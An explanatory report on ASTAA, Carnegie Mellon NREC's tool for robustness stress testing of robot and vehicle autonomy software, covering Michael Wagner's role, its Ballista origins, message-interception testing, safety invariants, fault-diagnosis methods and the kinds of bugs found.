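# Michael Wagner's work on robustness stress testing of autonomy software (ASTAA)

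## Michael Wagner and the origins of the project

Automated Stress Testing for Autonomy Architectures (ASTAA) is a tool for finding dangerous faults in autonomy software, which lets a robot or vehicle sense, plan and act without continuous human control. A team at Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC), which takes robotics technology from concept to commercial product, developed it in the 2010s. While a robot's software runs, ASTAA feeds it bad data, such as a sensor reading far outside the sensor's range or a speed that is not a number, and checks whether the robot does something unsafe. Michael Wagner, an engineer who had spent his early career on planetary rovers, managed the project.

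Engineers deliberately send a robot bad data during testing because it will also receive bad data in use. *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, 2018), the main account of ASTAA, gives the example of the ExoMars lander, whose loss cost $350 million. The lander's software calculated that it was on the ground when it was still several kilometers above Mars, probably because the programmers had not allowed for timing differences between sensors.

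Ordinary field trials are a poor way to find such faults. NREC's *Stress Testing for Autonomous Systems* points out that nobody can drive a vehicle through every combination of weather, sensor input and vehicle behavior. Testers also usually cannot reproduce the conditions of a trial, so they cannot compare old and new versions of the software in the same situation. ASTAA lets a tester create the rare input on demand, for a single component or the whole robot, without access to the source code. NREC is describing its own product here, and it claims only that field testing leaves gaps, while still calling it a valuable part of safety work.

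The US Department of Defense's Test Resource Management Center funded ASTAA through an Army contract, W900KK-11-C-0025. NREC's page suggests that the military was interested because the standardized tests for unmanned vehicles dealt mostly with physical characteristics such as mobility, endurance and operating temperature, and there was no equivalent for the software. ASTAA's funding was probably modest. According to slides from a 2014 ground robotics conference of the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), the center's whole program on testing unmanned and autonomous systems had four projects and a budget of $5.92 million that year.

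### Wagner's part in the work

Wagner built robots before he moved into software testing. According to a seminar biography from the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute, he led software implementation for five field expeditions between 1999 and 2006. He helped build Nomad, a robot that searched for meteorites in Antarctica, and designed control, localization and perception systems for the rovers Hyperion and Zoë. From 2006 he worked on robot safety and on ways to judge whether trust in autonomous machines is justified. According to the biography, he led system safety on the Autonomous Platform Demonstrator (APD) before managing ASTAA.

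APD was a nine-ton, six-wheeled unmanned ground vehicle for the US Army. Wagner designed its "safety monitor", a safeguard for the entire vehicle, according to *City Infrastructure for Safe Autonomy* (2017), a white paper from Edge Case Research, a company he co-founded. The Army's Developmental Test Command relied on the monitor when it cleared APD for experiments with soldiers.

The monitor is relevant to ASTAA because both need a definition of "unsafe" that a computer can check. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) describe a vehicle driven by complicated software that usually works but that nobody fully trusts. A separate, much simpler program checks the vehicle's state and shuts it down if, for example, it goes too fast. They say the hard part is defining "safe" cleverly enough, and that the same definitions help decide whether a test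 has passed or failed. ASTAA uses such definitions, called safety invariants, which are conditions that must always hold, such as a speed limit. Wagner may have brought the idea over from APD, but no source credits him with doing so.

According to the white paper, Wagner was ASTAA's project manager, and Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor of computer engineering, was its principal investigator, the researcher who heads a funded project. Wagner is also a co-author of papers that came out of the work. He is fifth of seven authors on the 2018 paper. On a 2015 paper about working out which combinations of values trigger a fault, he is third of four, after Paul Vernaza and David Guttendorf and before Koopman. He is eighth of nine on *Robustness Inside Out Testing* (2020), the paper by Katz, Zizyte and colleagues about ASTAA's successor project.

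These positions show that Wagner took part in the research over several years and was not the lead author of any of the three papers, but little else. A middle author of an engineering paper may have contributed a central idea, spent months programming, or kept the project funded and on schedule. The 2018 paper has no statement of who contributed what. Hutchison and colleagues report that three of the authors independently classified the bug reports, but don't name them. Credit for the method therefore belongs to the team and to an older project that Koopman led.

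### Edge Case Research and Switchboard

Wagner was a Senior Commercialization Specialist at NREC. While he managed ASTAA, he was also chief executive of Edge Case Research, a Pittsburgh company he and Koopman had started, which sold testing and safety consulting to makers of robots and autonomous vehicles. The company's 2017 white paper gives its founding year as 2014 in one place and as 2013 in the founders' résumés.

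Edge Case Research also turned ASTAA into a product. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) lists Switchboard, a tool that tested software and hardware interfaces, as ASTAA's "commercial tool build-out". Inknowvation's *Edge Case Research LLC*, a profile in a database of small-business research awards, records a 2015 award of $1,149,621 from the Office of the Secretary of Defense for "Stress Testing Robustness to Exceptional Situations in Simulation". The award's title is close to ASTAA's subject, but the entry names no product, so it is unclear whether the award paid for Switchboard. The same profile lists a Navy award of about $1.7 million in 2019 for detecting hidden errors in combat-system software.

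By then the company was working on mistakes in perception as well as bad values in messages. A vision system might, for example, miss a pedestrian next to a light pole. The company's tool for perception mistakes was Hologram. Autonomous Vehicle International reported an investment round for Hologram, identified Wagner as chief executive, and described the company's part in creating UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products.

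In October 2024 Wagner stepped down as chief executive of Edge Case Research. The company's *Edge Case Appoints Nathan Parker as New Chief Executive Officer* announced that Parker, who came from the autonomous-truck company Kodiak Robotics, would take over and that Wagner would continue as chief product officer. It is unclear whether Wagner still holds that position in 2026. The company has since launched Guardian, a platform that links a system's design documents, hazard analyses and test evidence and tracks how its risks change. Help Net Security's report on the launch, *Edge Case launches Guardian, an AI platform for tracking risk*, quotes Parker and does not mention Wagner.

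The company also probably no longer sells robustness testing as a separate product. Guardian uses test results as one of several kinds of evidence, which is different from generating the tests. An undated profile on a US Navy site, NAVAIR's *Company Profile*, lists hazard analyses, fault trees and safety assessment reports among the company's services, but not stress testing. HigherGov (2025), a database of government contracts, shows that the company's recent defense work includes an Air Force award of up to $1.25 million for the autonomous inspection of confined spaces, a subject some way from ASTAA. None of this proves that Switchboard is gone, since the company could still be using it for consulting clients without advertising it.

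### Ballista, the earlier tool

ASTAA's method descends from Ballista, a project Koopman started at Carnegie Mellon in the mid-1990s to test operating systems. Robustness is the degree to which a system works correctly when its inputs are invalid or its conditions stressful. A program can handle every input its developers planned for correctly and still not be robust. *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components* (Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek, 1998) cites the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket on flight 501. The rocket reused navigation software from Ariane 4, which failed under Ariane 5's different flight conditions.

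Ballista's central component was a dictionary of test values, sorted by data type. For whole numbers, the dictionary held 0, 1, −1, the largest integer the machine can store, and numbers at or next to powers of two. For pointers, which are addresses in memory, it included the null pointer and the address of memory the program had already freed. Many of these are exceptional values, inputs likely to break software because programmers forget about them. Just 190 values across 20 data types were enough to test 233 operating-system functions.

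Ballista tested a function by looking up the types of its inputs and trying every combination of the values listed for those types. A function with three inputs and ten candidate values for each would be called a thousand times. Each test was a single call. The tool first set up whatever the call needed, such as a file open for reading, and afterward checked for a crash or a hang and cleaned up. Nobody had to describe what the function was supposed to do, because the only requirement was that it not crash or hang.

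The dictionary also included ordinary values because a program given only bad inputs may correctly reject the first one and never process the one it handles badly. In several operating systems, for example, the function that writes data to a file returned normally when told to write zero bytes, whatever its other inputs were, but crashed when given a sensible length and a null pointer. Ordinary values matter for the same reason when testing robots.

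Software regarded as mature performed poorly. Kropp and colleagues found robustness problems in 42% to 63% of the functions they tested on the first ten operating systems. Hutchison and colleagues report that the project eventually covered 30 systems, including Windows 95 through XP, and that most had failure rates above 10%. The testers also found 57 functions that could crash an entire operating system when called once with invalid inputs. One dictionary exposed faults in many systems, which suggested that programmers tend to forget the same cases.

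Ballista takes its test values from a dictionary, whereas fuzz testing, or fuzzing, in its simplest form sends a program random data until something breaks. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin tested Unix programs this way with a tool called Fuzz. Random data needs no preparation, but it rarely contains the values that cause trouble. A random 32-bit integer has about one chance in four billion of being the largest one, a value Ballista tried every time. Koopman and Wagner call robustness testing "a targeted, specialized form of fuzzing". Such targeted testing finds only faults that some value in the dictionary can trigger, and Kropp and colleagues acknowledged that their list did not cover all possible exceptional conditions.

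Both methods can find a missing check, which a review of the existing code easily misses. Programmers often judge a set of tests by code coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run. But if nobody wrote the line that rejects a null pointer, coverage can't show that it is missing. *Mutation Testing* (2016), a blog post from the same group of researchers, gives this as the main reason for robustness testing and adds that software that has never gone through it is typically not robust.

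### Why a robot is harder to test than an operating system

An operating system offers functions for other programs to call, but a robot's software usually consists of many separate programs that send each other messages. Many of the robots that the ASTAA team tested used the Robot Operating System (ROS), which is an open-source collection of libraries and tools for building robot software, despite its name. In ROS, each program is called a node. One node might read a sensor, another maintain a map, and a third plan the robot's path.

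A message has a fixed set of fields, each holding one named value. A message reporting a robot's movement, for example, might begin with a timestamp and a sequence number, then give the robot's position and orientation, its speed along each axis and its rate of turning. The speeds and rate of turning are floating-point numbers, the format computers use for decimals, which also allows the special values infinity and NaN ("not a number"). A planner that receives the message has to process whatever values the fields contain. A message field is therefore the natural place to insert a bad value, whereas Ballista had used function inputs.

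That difference alone would have required few changes to Ballista, but Hutchison and colleagues argue that four properties of autonomy software required larger ones.

Autonomy software is *stateful*, meaning its response to an input depends on what it has stored from earlier inputs. A robot exploring a building uses its camera or laser scanner to build a model of its surroundings, which it updates as it moves. An operating system also stores things, but mostly as a by-product of its work, whereas a robot needs its stored model to act. A tester who sends a single bad message to a robot that has just started up, with no map and no mission, may therefore learn very little.

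It is also *temporal*, meaning that order and timing matter. A mobile robot may drive to one point, gather data on the way, and use the data to compute the next point, so a test of the robot has to extend over a sequence of messages. Much traditional software takes an input and returns an output without regard to timing.

The software is *distributed* over several programs or controllers. A robot's wheel controllers, map generator and perception system may all communicate over a shared network. ASTAA's designers used this property because a tool on the network can read and change the messages without altering the programs.

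Finally, autonomy software is *cyber-physical*, meaning that it controls a machine that can hurt someone. Ballista's testers looked for crashes and hangs, but a vehicle that stops when its software crashes may be quite safe. A vehicle that keeps running and exceeds its speed limit near people is far more dangerous, and testers looking only for crashes and hangs would miss it. To catch such failures, testers need to know what the machine must never do, and Ballista was designed not to require this knowledge.

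Feedback loops in physical control create a second difficulty. A controller reads the wheel speed, compares it with the target speed, adjusts the motor and reads the speed again, so each reading depends partly on the previous command. If a tester replaces the readings with an invented series, the controller's commands no longer affect what it reads, which breaks the loop. The team's main solution was to leave the robot running with its loops intact and change only chosen fields in the messages already passing between its programs.

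## How ASTAA tests a running robot

ASTAA tests a robot in three stages. A person describes the robot's software and what counts as unsafe behavior, the tool generates test cases from that description, and a program called the test runner applies them to the running robot and checks for failures. A fault that ASTAA found in a robotic vehicle illustrates these stages. The vehicle's speed limit worked when it drove forward but not in reverse. Its software compared the speed with the limit without taking the absolute value, so reverse speeds, which were negative, always counted as below the limit. Hutchison and colleagues give the cause of the fault but not the details of the test, so the message names and numbers for this vehicle below are illustrative.

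### Writing the test specification

The tester first writes a test specification, mostly from the robot's existing documentation. It lists the channels on which the robot's programs exchange messages, the types of message on each channel and the fields in each type. It also gives the steps for starting and shutting down the robot. For the vehicle, the specification might list a channel named "drive", which carries messages of type "DriveCommand" with two fields, gear and speed.

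The specification also contains the safety invariants. A simple invariant checks one quantity against a bound, such as a speed limit of 5 meters per second or a deadline for a reply. A complex invariant relates two or more quantities, often over time. Hutchison and colleagues give the example of a machine whose fans must not stay off for more than ten seconds while its motors are on. The tester writes each invariant in a form a computer can evaluate, either as a state machine or as a formula in a logic that can express time limits. Templates help translate English requirements into these forms.

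Without the speed invariant, ASTAA would have missed the reverse-gear fault, because no program crashed or stopped responding.

Invariants are easy to get wrong, though. If the tester had also forgotten the absolute value, the check would have had the same fault as the vehicle. Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems*, describe a similar mistake with speeds measured along two axes. A drone moving at 4 meters per second along each axis has a total speed of about 5.7, so it exceeds a limit of 5 even though neither reading does. They found that the open-source drone software ArduPilot exceeded its speed limit in this way during normal operation, with no bad data.

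Most of the robots the team tested came without a safety specification that a computer could check, so the testers often had to work out invariants themselves. For example, if the documents did not state how often a program should send messages, the testers could measure the longest gap in a normal run and flag any gap three times as long. For a robot arm, they could draw boxes around the robot's parts and use a simulator to check whether the boxes overlapped. Zizyte and colleagues concede that testers working this way may miss safety requirements the developers had in mind but never wrote down.

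Testers can also do without invariants. Katz, Hutchison and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Execution Anomalies As an Oracle for Autonomy Software Robustness*, recorded profiles of normal runs, grouped similar ones and flagged any new run that fitted none of the groups. Testers then do not have to define "unsafe", but an unusual run may be harmless, so somebody still has to check the flagged runs.

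### Generating the test cases

ASTAA's test cases are lists of rules for changing the messages on a running robot. Each rule has the same form:

> For all messages of type *A* on channel *X* between times *t*₁ and *t*₂, set field *f* to value *v*.

The channel, message type and field come from the test specification. The tool picks the times at random and takes the value from a dictionary of exceptional values, which the team took from earlier work such as Ballista and extended. A rule for the vehicle might set speed to −100 in all DriveCommand messages on the drive channel between 40 and 42 seconds.

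The rule doesn't mention the gear field, so ASTAA doesn't change it. ASTAA also doesn't change messages outside the two seconds or on other channels. Changing chosen fields of live messages is called interception testing, and it has two main advantages over sending the robot invented messages.

ASTAA leaves the robot's control loops intact, so a tester can check whether a loop stays stable when a single reading is wildly wrong, as may happen with a noisy sensor.

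The other advantage of interception is that normal traffic puts the robot into states that the tester would otherwise have to set up. To find the reverse-gear fault with invented messages, a tester would have to start the vehicle, complete any exchange of messages it requires before driving, put it into reverse and then send the bad speed. With interception, an ordinary mission that includes some reversing takes care of the setup. The normal messages that follow a bad value can also help reveal a fault, because a program that averages recent readings may store the bad value and cause no visible trouble until more readings arrive.

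The tester still needs some luck. Suppose the vehicle spends 5% of its mission in reverse and ASTAA chooses one short period at random for each test. Even if every test set the right field to the right value, the tester would need about 45 tests for a 90% chance that at least one took place while the vehicle was reversing.

### Running the tests

During a test, ASTAA sits between the robot's programs. Small pieces of software called protocol modules translate between the test case and the robot's message format. The team wrote reusable modules for several formats, including ROS and CAN, a network common in cars. Once the right module exists and the specification is complete, the tests run without further work from the tester.

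In the example, the vehicle is backing out of a parking space at 1 meter per second when the rule takes effect. ASTAA changes the requested speed from −1 to −100. The vehicle's software checks whether −100 is greater than 5, finds that it is not, and passes the command to the motors. The vehicle accelerates backward, and the test runner records a violation as soon as the absolute value of the measured speed exceeds 5.

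The test runner can detect crashes and hangs through ROS or by repeatedly checking the operating system's list of running programs. It checks the safety invariants by reading the values in the messages, so it doesn't need the source code. It can do this during the test or afterward from a recording. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (Caldas, Piñera García and colleagues, 2024) calls these online and offline monitoring. The ASTAA team used both, depending on the robot.

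ASTAA also logs every message, changed or unchanged, to keep a record of what happened in a failed run. The test case alone is not enough to reproduce a failure because sensor noise and small timing differences can make the same rules produce different results.

### Finding the cause of a failure

A log may contain thousands of messages, each with many fields, and most of them are unrelated to the failure. If the software can replay a log, ASTAA tries to reduce it in two steps.

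The tool first shortens the log with delta debugging, a technique that the computer scientist Andreas Zeller published in 1999. It removes a block of messages and replays the rest. If the failure still occurs, it discards the block. If not, it puts the block back and tries another or a smaller one. It stops when removing anything more would make the failure disappear. For the vehicle, perhaps a single DriveCommand message would remain, with the gear set to reverse and the speed to −100. On the Husky, a small wheeled robot, Katz and colleagues used delta debugging to cut a recording of a few thousand messages to one.

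ASTAA then uses Hierarchical Product Set Learning (HPSL), a method that Wagner helped to develop, to find out which fields in the remaining messages matter. Vernaza, Guttendorf and colleagues (2015), in *Learning product set models of fault triggers in high-dimensional software interfaces*, designed HPSL to choose its own tests because a rare fault may leave too few existing failures to learn from. It uses a binary search. Put simply, the tool can restore half of the fields to harmless values and run the test again. If the failure persists, it can ignore that half and divide the other. If only one field out of 1,000 matters, about ten such tests can find it, whereas checking one field at a time could take 1,000. The search takes longer when several fields matter together, but it works well in the common case where only a few do.

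HPSL also finds fields that must have a normal value for the failure to occur. In the vehicle's case, the bad speed causes the failure only when the gear field is set to "reverse", which is a normal value.

The result is a product set, which is a list of triggering values for each field that matters. Suppose the tool tries the gears forward and reverse and the speeds −100, −10, −1, 1, 10 and 100. The product set would be:

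> gear ∈ {reverse}, speed ∈ {−100, −10}

Any gear from the first list combined with any speed from the second triggers the fault. These lists are much more useful to a programmer than a log because they point to large negative speeds in reverse gear, and therefore to the missing absolute value. Vernaza and colleagues report that the method helped debug a commercial autonomous ground vehicle.

Some members of the team later described three weaknesses of HPSL in *Active Learning Omnivariate Decision Trees for Fault Diagnosis in Robotic Systems* (Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, 2024). First, a list of values is imprecise. In the example above, −1 is safe and −10 is not, but the product set doesn't show that the boundary is at −5. Second, HPSL assumes that the fields are independent, which isn't always true. Suppose a program fails when it receives an image whose width times height is more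 than 1,000. Images of 10 by 1,000 and 1,000 by 10 both trigger the fault. A product set that includes both must allow 10 and 1,000 for each field, so it wrongly includes an image of 10 by 10. Third, the last step of HPSL tries field values exhaustively, which takes many tests.

Their replacement, ALO-Trees, describes a fault with a decision tree whose questions look like conditions in a program, such as whether *x* times *y* is less than some number. It chooses new tests where the current tree is least certain. It was more accurate than HPSL on all but two of the faults they tried and needed 35% to 50% fewer tests. One of the two exceptions involved nine fields, possibly too many for ALO-Trees, and neither method could describe the second. The comparison used short Python functions that imitated the faults, not the robots, so it is better evidence of how well ALO-Trees describes faults than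 of how much time it would save on a real robot.

### Costs and shortcuts

Interception can be hard to set up. On many robots, all the programs share one message bus, so a message reaches its recipients directly. ASTAA has to replace the bus with a star, in which each program connects only to a central gateway that can change the messages. On a physical robot, this requires modifying the hardware. In a simulation, the tester has to reroute the channels, which increases the load on the network.

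A simpler way to intercept messages in ROS is to redirect them through an extra node. *ROS Help Desk* (2025), which presents an AI tool for diagnosing ROS errors, describes testing the tool with a node that could corrupt, delay or drop camera and laser-scanner messages. ASTAA's basic rule only changes values, so it does not cover delayed or missing messages.

The ASTAA team avoided full interception when it could. Some parts of a robot, such as a library that converts coordinates, have no feedback loop, so their output doesn't affect the input they receive next. A tester can run such a part alone, replay a recorded log to it and change fields in the log, with no simulator and no rerouting. More than half of the bugs that ASTAA found came from tests of separate parts. Replay seems to have become the team's usual method by 2021, since Zizyte and colleagues describe making all their changes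 during replay of logs from demonstrations and developers' own tests. The drawback is that changing one message doesn't update the rest of the log. If the changed message would have made the robot turn left, the log still shows it going straight.

Testers can also add complete fake messages to the network between the live ones, without changing or removing any. The real feedback still gets through, but with this method testers can't change a field in the same message that carries the feedback. For parts without control loops, they can write code that sets up the required state and then send the bad input directly, as Ballista did. This gives them more control over the state but takes more manual work.

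As another shortcut, the team usually skipped timestamp, sequence number and version number fields. The receiving program often rejected a message with a bad value in one of these fields at once, so the test never reached the more interesting code behind that check. Skipping them was probably sensible with limited testing time, but skipping timestamps could hide faults such as mishandling time that runs backward or accepting old data. Koopman and Wagner include failures with both causes in their list of those ASTAA found.

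### Random tests and guided search

ASTAA chooses its tests largely at random, and the published descriptions do not mention using the result of one test to choose the next. Many later tools use earlier results or the robot's current state, and there is good evidence that this helps when a failure depends on timing. In *Securing Autonomous Service Robots through Fuzzing, Detection, and Mitigation* (2020), researchers tried to make a robot come within 5 centimeters of an obstacle by feeding it false sensor values. Random fuzzing succeeded in 5 of 30 trials. A tool that monitored the robot and its surroundings and sent the false values at a suitable moment succeeded in all 30. A similar tool could wait until the vehicle above was in reverse before sending it false values.

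The closest recent counterpart to ASTAA is a University of Michigan method described in *Unsupervised testing of autonomy software* (Hickey and Vlahopoulos, 2026). It also changes messages on their way between programs, by redirecting ROS topics or altering network packets, but it chooses the changes with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm runs a group of tests, scores them, and makes the next group by combining and varying the best ones. Tests score higher when they cause more severe failures compared with a run without faults, for example when the vehicle strays further from its path or exceeds its speed by more. The algorithm also favors tests that differ from each other, so that it doesn't keep finding the same failure. The work grew out of a project with the US Army's ground vehicle center, which Hickey, Vlahopoulos and Smereka (2024) described in *Elements of Unsupervised Testing for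 Software Systems of Autonomous Vehicles*.

They tested a simulated vehicle that followed another in a convoy, and interfered with its GPS by blocking the signal, shifting the reported position or making it drift. The algorithm chose when each fault started, how long it lasted and how large it was. It found many more failure-causing conditions than random changes did. In the last round of tests, a shift of only 1.1 meters combined with a drift of 0.1 meters per second made the vehicle fail.

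ASTAA would probably have missed that failure. Its dictionary holds exceptional values, so it would not include a plausible position that is wrong by about a meter, and an ASTAA rule sets a field to a fixed value instead of letting it drift. But the Michigan demonstration covered only three kinds of GPS fault on one simulated vehicle, and would not have shown whether the software could handle a speed of NaN. A genetic algorithm also needs a score that improves as a test gets closer to failure. When a check for NaN is missing, the score does not improve in this way, because nearby ordinary numbers work normally, and trying NaN directly is much quicker. A tester with enough time would use both methods, because they find different faults.

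Later tools have kept other parts of ASTAA's approach. *DriveFuzz* (2022), which looks for poor driving to find faults in self-driving software, records all the ROS messages in a test and replays them to reproduce a failure. According to *RoboDx* (2026), fuzzers for robots now flag unstable control, violations of physical laws and breaches of safety policies, so checking for more than crashes is no longer unusual.

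Researchers still give little attention to testing the messages between a robot's programs. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) surveys 247 papers on robot testing and counts 43 about simulation but only seven about integration tests, which check whether components work correctly together. Following international standards, it defines "stress testing" more narrowly than the ASTAA team does, as overloading a system or depriving it of memory or computing power. ASTAA mostly does neither, so "robustness testing" is the more accurate term for it.

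## The faults that ASTAA found

The ASTAA team tested 17 systems over five years, among them humanoid robots, industrial robot arms and unmanned vehicles for air, land and sea. The vehicle systems included the motion-planning software for an autonomous helicopter, the planner of an unmanned naval vessel, and a kit that makes ground vehicles autonomous.

Hutchison and colleagues analyzed the bug reports from 11 projects, covering four years of testing. Because of confidentiality, they had to leave some systems out of the totals and could not report results for any system by name. They had no reason to think the omitted systems' results would differ. Three of the authors sorted the bugs using the same definitions and settled their disagreements by discussion.

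The ASTAA team reported more than 150 bugs, although its percentages fit a total of about 145. Some bug reports lacked the detail needed to sort them, so the figures are based on different numbers of bugs. In a 2018 blog post, *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software (ICSE 2018)*, the team calls the bugs "significant", but it did not rate their severity in the analysis.

### Crashes, hangs and unsafe behavior

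About 69% of the bugs (100) were crashes or hangs, which Ballista could also detect. That share partly reflects what the testers were able to look for, so it doesn't show that safety invariants added little. In systems without a safety specification, the testers could not check for much besides crashes and hangs. In one system that had a specification, 64% of the bugs violated it without causing a crash or a hang.

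The testers found 19 bugs using invariants they had worked out themselves, 11 with simple invariants and 8 with complex ones. The developers fixed most of these bugs, which suggests the testers had usually guessed the requirements correctly.

About 5% of the bugs appeared without any bad data. Most of these were configuration errors, such as calling a library in a format that a newer version no longer accepted. Hutchison and colleagues were surprised to find so many. They suspect that ASTAA's unusual tests ran code that the developers' tests rarely reached.

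### Normal messages before and after the bad value

Many faults appear only if the robot also receives normal messages before or after the bad value. The team called these scaffolding messages. Of the 133 bugs that the authors could classify in this respect, 74 (56%) needed them:

| Normal messages needed | Bugs |
|---|---|
| None | 59 |
| Before the bad value only | 36 |
| After the bad value only | 14 |
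| Both before and after | 24 |

A tester who sent one bad message to a newly started program and then stopped would have missed more than half of these bugs.

### Why changing one field is often enough

Mutation dimensionality is the number of fields a tester must alter in normal traffic, and the number of times they must do so, to trigger a fault. It was usually low. A single bad value in a single field triggered 61 bugs, or 42%. Another 32 (22%) needed changes to several fields, but only in one message. Just 12 needed bad data more than once.

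These percentages include bugs that needed no bad data and bugs whose dimensionality the authors could not determine. One bad message was enough to trigger 93 (89%) of the other 105 bugs.

Hutchison and colleagues found that many of the faults were still complex, depending on particular values in 10 to 14 fields. Suppose a robot's planner crashes when a destination coordinate is NaN, but only if the robot is in automatic mode, has a map, has its brake off and meets ten other conditions. The crash then depends on 14 fields, but 13 of them already have suitable values during an ordinary mission, so the tester needs to change only the coordinate.

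This is why altering live messages works much better than inventing them. If a tester has ten candidate values for each of the 14 fields and only one of the ten is suitable, a randomly invented message has a 1 in 10¹⁴ chance of having all 14 right. At a thousand tests per second, finding such a message would take about 3,000 years on average. A tester who alters live messages only has to pick the right field out of 14 and the right value out of ten, which takes about 140 tests on average.

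The size of the advantage depends on the assumptions. If half the values for each field were suitable, the tester would need about 16,000 invented messages or 28 altered ones.

The low dimensionality may also result partly from how ASTAA searches. Random changes are much more likely to hit a fault that needs one bad value than one that needs three particular bad values at once. Robots may have many faults that need several bad values, which ASTAA rarely found.

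### A speed that is never over the limit

Computers store NaN when a calculation has no numerical answer, such as zero divided by zero. A program might calculate speed by dividing the distance between two position readings by the time between them. If it receives the same reading twice, with the same timestamp, the result is NaN. Nearly all arithmetic with NaN gives NaN, so the value can spread through several programs before it does any harm.

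One robot that the team tested compared its current speed with a limit. In simplified form, the check was:

> if speed > limit, slow down

A computer treats both "NaN is greater than 5" and "NaN is less than 5" as false. So when the robot's speed was NaN, its software never detected that it was over the limit, and the robot sped up indefinitely.

Hutchison and colleagues recommend writing checks so that a false comparison leads to the safe action:

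> if speed < limit, continue; otherwise, stop

A NaN speed now stops the robot. A speed of −100 still passes, as in the reverse-gear fault, so the programmer also has to take the absolute value.

Zizyte and colleagues found that negative or NaN speed commands led to violations in several systems. They suspected that developers had written the check for excessive speed as "not (speed < limit)". That would explain the negative speeds but not the NaNs. Since "NaN < limit" is false, "not (NaN < limit)" is true, and the check catches the NaN. The simpler check "speed > limit" misses both, so it is a more likely culprit. With a limit of 5, the possible checks give these results:

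| Speed | speed > 5 | not (speed < 5) | not (absolute speed < 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | caught | caught | caught |
| −100 | missed | missed | caught |
| NaN | missed | caught | caught |

### A loop that never ends

Robot software often keeps angles between −π and π radians, so that one direction does not have many different values. A simple way to bring a large angle into this range is to subtract full turns:

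> while angle > π, subtract 2π from angle

An angle of 7 becomes about 0.72 after one subtraction, and the loop ends. With an angle of 10¹⁷, the loop never ends because the subtraction leaves the angle unchanged. Double precision, a common format for decimals, stores only about 16 significant digits, so near 10¹⁷ the numbers it can store are 16 apart. Subtracting 2π should lower the angle by about 6.3, but the computer rounds the result to the nearest number it can store, which is 10¹⁷ itself.

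One system that the ASTAA team tested hung when it was given a large enough angle. The software repeatedly subtracted 2π from the angle, but rounding left such a large number unchanged, so the loop never ended. In single precision, which stores fewer digits than double precision, this happens to angles above about 134 million. Infinity also causes an endless loop, because infinity minus 2π is still infinity.

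Even a smaller angle, such as 10¹⁰, needs about 1.6 billion subtractions, which could take a few seconds. *Radians normalize issue*, an undated bug report by edibucura about software for a student robotics competition, describes how static electricity can corrupt a sensor reading and make the robot's heading almost infinite. The program then gets stuck in the loop for several seconds. A real sensor can therefore send bad values similar to a tester's.

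The 3D graphics program Blender had the same endless loop. Its developers replaced the loop with a function that divides the angle by a full turn and returns the remainder in one step. This prevents the hang, but at 10¹⁷ radians, neighboring floating-point values are more than two full turns apart, so a robot can't use the remainder to determine which way it is facing. It would be safer to reject the reading.

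### How many faults simple checks would have stopped

A wrapper is a check placed in front of a module that rejects or corrects bad input. Hutchison and colleagues judged that wrappers could have prevented most of the bugs:

| Wrapper that would have prevented the bug | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Sanitization | 58 |
| Consistency check | 40 |
| None | 14 |

If they counted each bug only once, wrappers would have stopped 98 of 112, or about 88%.

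A sanitization wrapper checks one value at a time. It can reject NaN, infinity or an empty object, or enforce a limit. It would have stopped the NaN speed, the huge angle and an infinite joint angle that, according to Koopman, caused "unsafe wind-milling".

A consistency wrapper checks whether several values fit together. For example, a message might describe an image as 20 by 20 pixels but give its size as 100 pixels instead of 400. The team also found configuration values that gave both the sine and the cosine of an angle as 0. Either value is possible alone, but their squares must add up to 1.

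Wrappers are less useful against timing faults. Koopman's list of problems includes programs that add or remove items at the wrong moment in a changing list, such as the objects a robot has detected. Every item may be valid, so checking the values would not help.

Wrappers would probably help less with robot faults in general than the 88% suggests, because ASTAA finds faults by inserting the same exceptional values that wrappers are designed to block. A wrapper would not block a plausible position that is wrong by a meter. The robot also needs something safe to do after a wrapper rejects a value. A slow ground vehicle can usually stop, but a drone that loses its speed reading still has to stay in the air.

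Even so, these results are a good reason to add wrappers. They take little effort to write and little computation to run, and a programmer can reject NaN without knowing where it might come from.

### Faults in four open-source robots

Zizyte and colleagues later published results for four open-source systems, which they named. Wagner is not listed as an author on their paper. One recording they altered was of a demonstration called Disco, in which the Fetch robot moves its arm through a series of points.

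| System | Type | Bugs | Bugs that violated a safety invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArduPilot | Drone software | 16 | 2 |
| Fetch | Warehouse robot | 12 | 4 |
| TurtleBot | Small rover | 5 | 2 |
| Niryo One | Robot arm | 1 | 1 |

ArduPilot and TurtleBot exceeded their speed limits. Fetch sent some messages less often than it should have, which is dangerous because a robot may be unable to stop in time if data about an obstacle arrives late. A malformed goal also made Fetch bend several arm joints beyond their limits. On the Niryo One, an invalid joystick input made the arm hit the robot's own body.

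Nine of the 34 bugs (26%) violated a safety invariant. A tester looking only for crashes would have missed these nine, including the only bug in the Niryo One.

The bug counts do not rank the four systems, because the researchers estimated the totals by treating each altered field in each test scenario as a separate bug. One missing check that affected five fields could therefore count as five bugs. A system with more fields or more recorded scenarios also gives testers more chances to find bugs.

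The same researchers reported on five proprietary systems, labeled A to E. System A, an unmanned ground vehicle platform, was the only one with a concrete safety specification. Of its 27 bugs, 22 (81%) were invariant violations, and 11 of those involved complex invariants. The paper's text and table contradict each other on systems B and C, so those counts are not reliable. Systems D and E had only four bugs between them.

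The System A results again suggest that testers find more unsafe behavior when someone has written down what "unsafe" means. However, System A may be the same system that produced the 64% figure in 2018, with the bugs counted differently, so the two results should not count as independent evidence.

### Limits of the evidence

NREC advertises ASTAA as a way to find problems that other tests are unlikely to find. The published data cannot confirm this because, as Hutchison and colleagues acknowledge, they did not compare ASTAA with other methods under controlled conditions. The developers had missed the bugs ASTAA found, but another method might have found them just as quickly.

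The published results also give the number of bugs but not the number of tests. Kropp and colleagues could report the share of an operating system's functions that failed, but readers cannot calculate a similar rate for the robots or tell whether a system with many bugs was less robust or was tested more.

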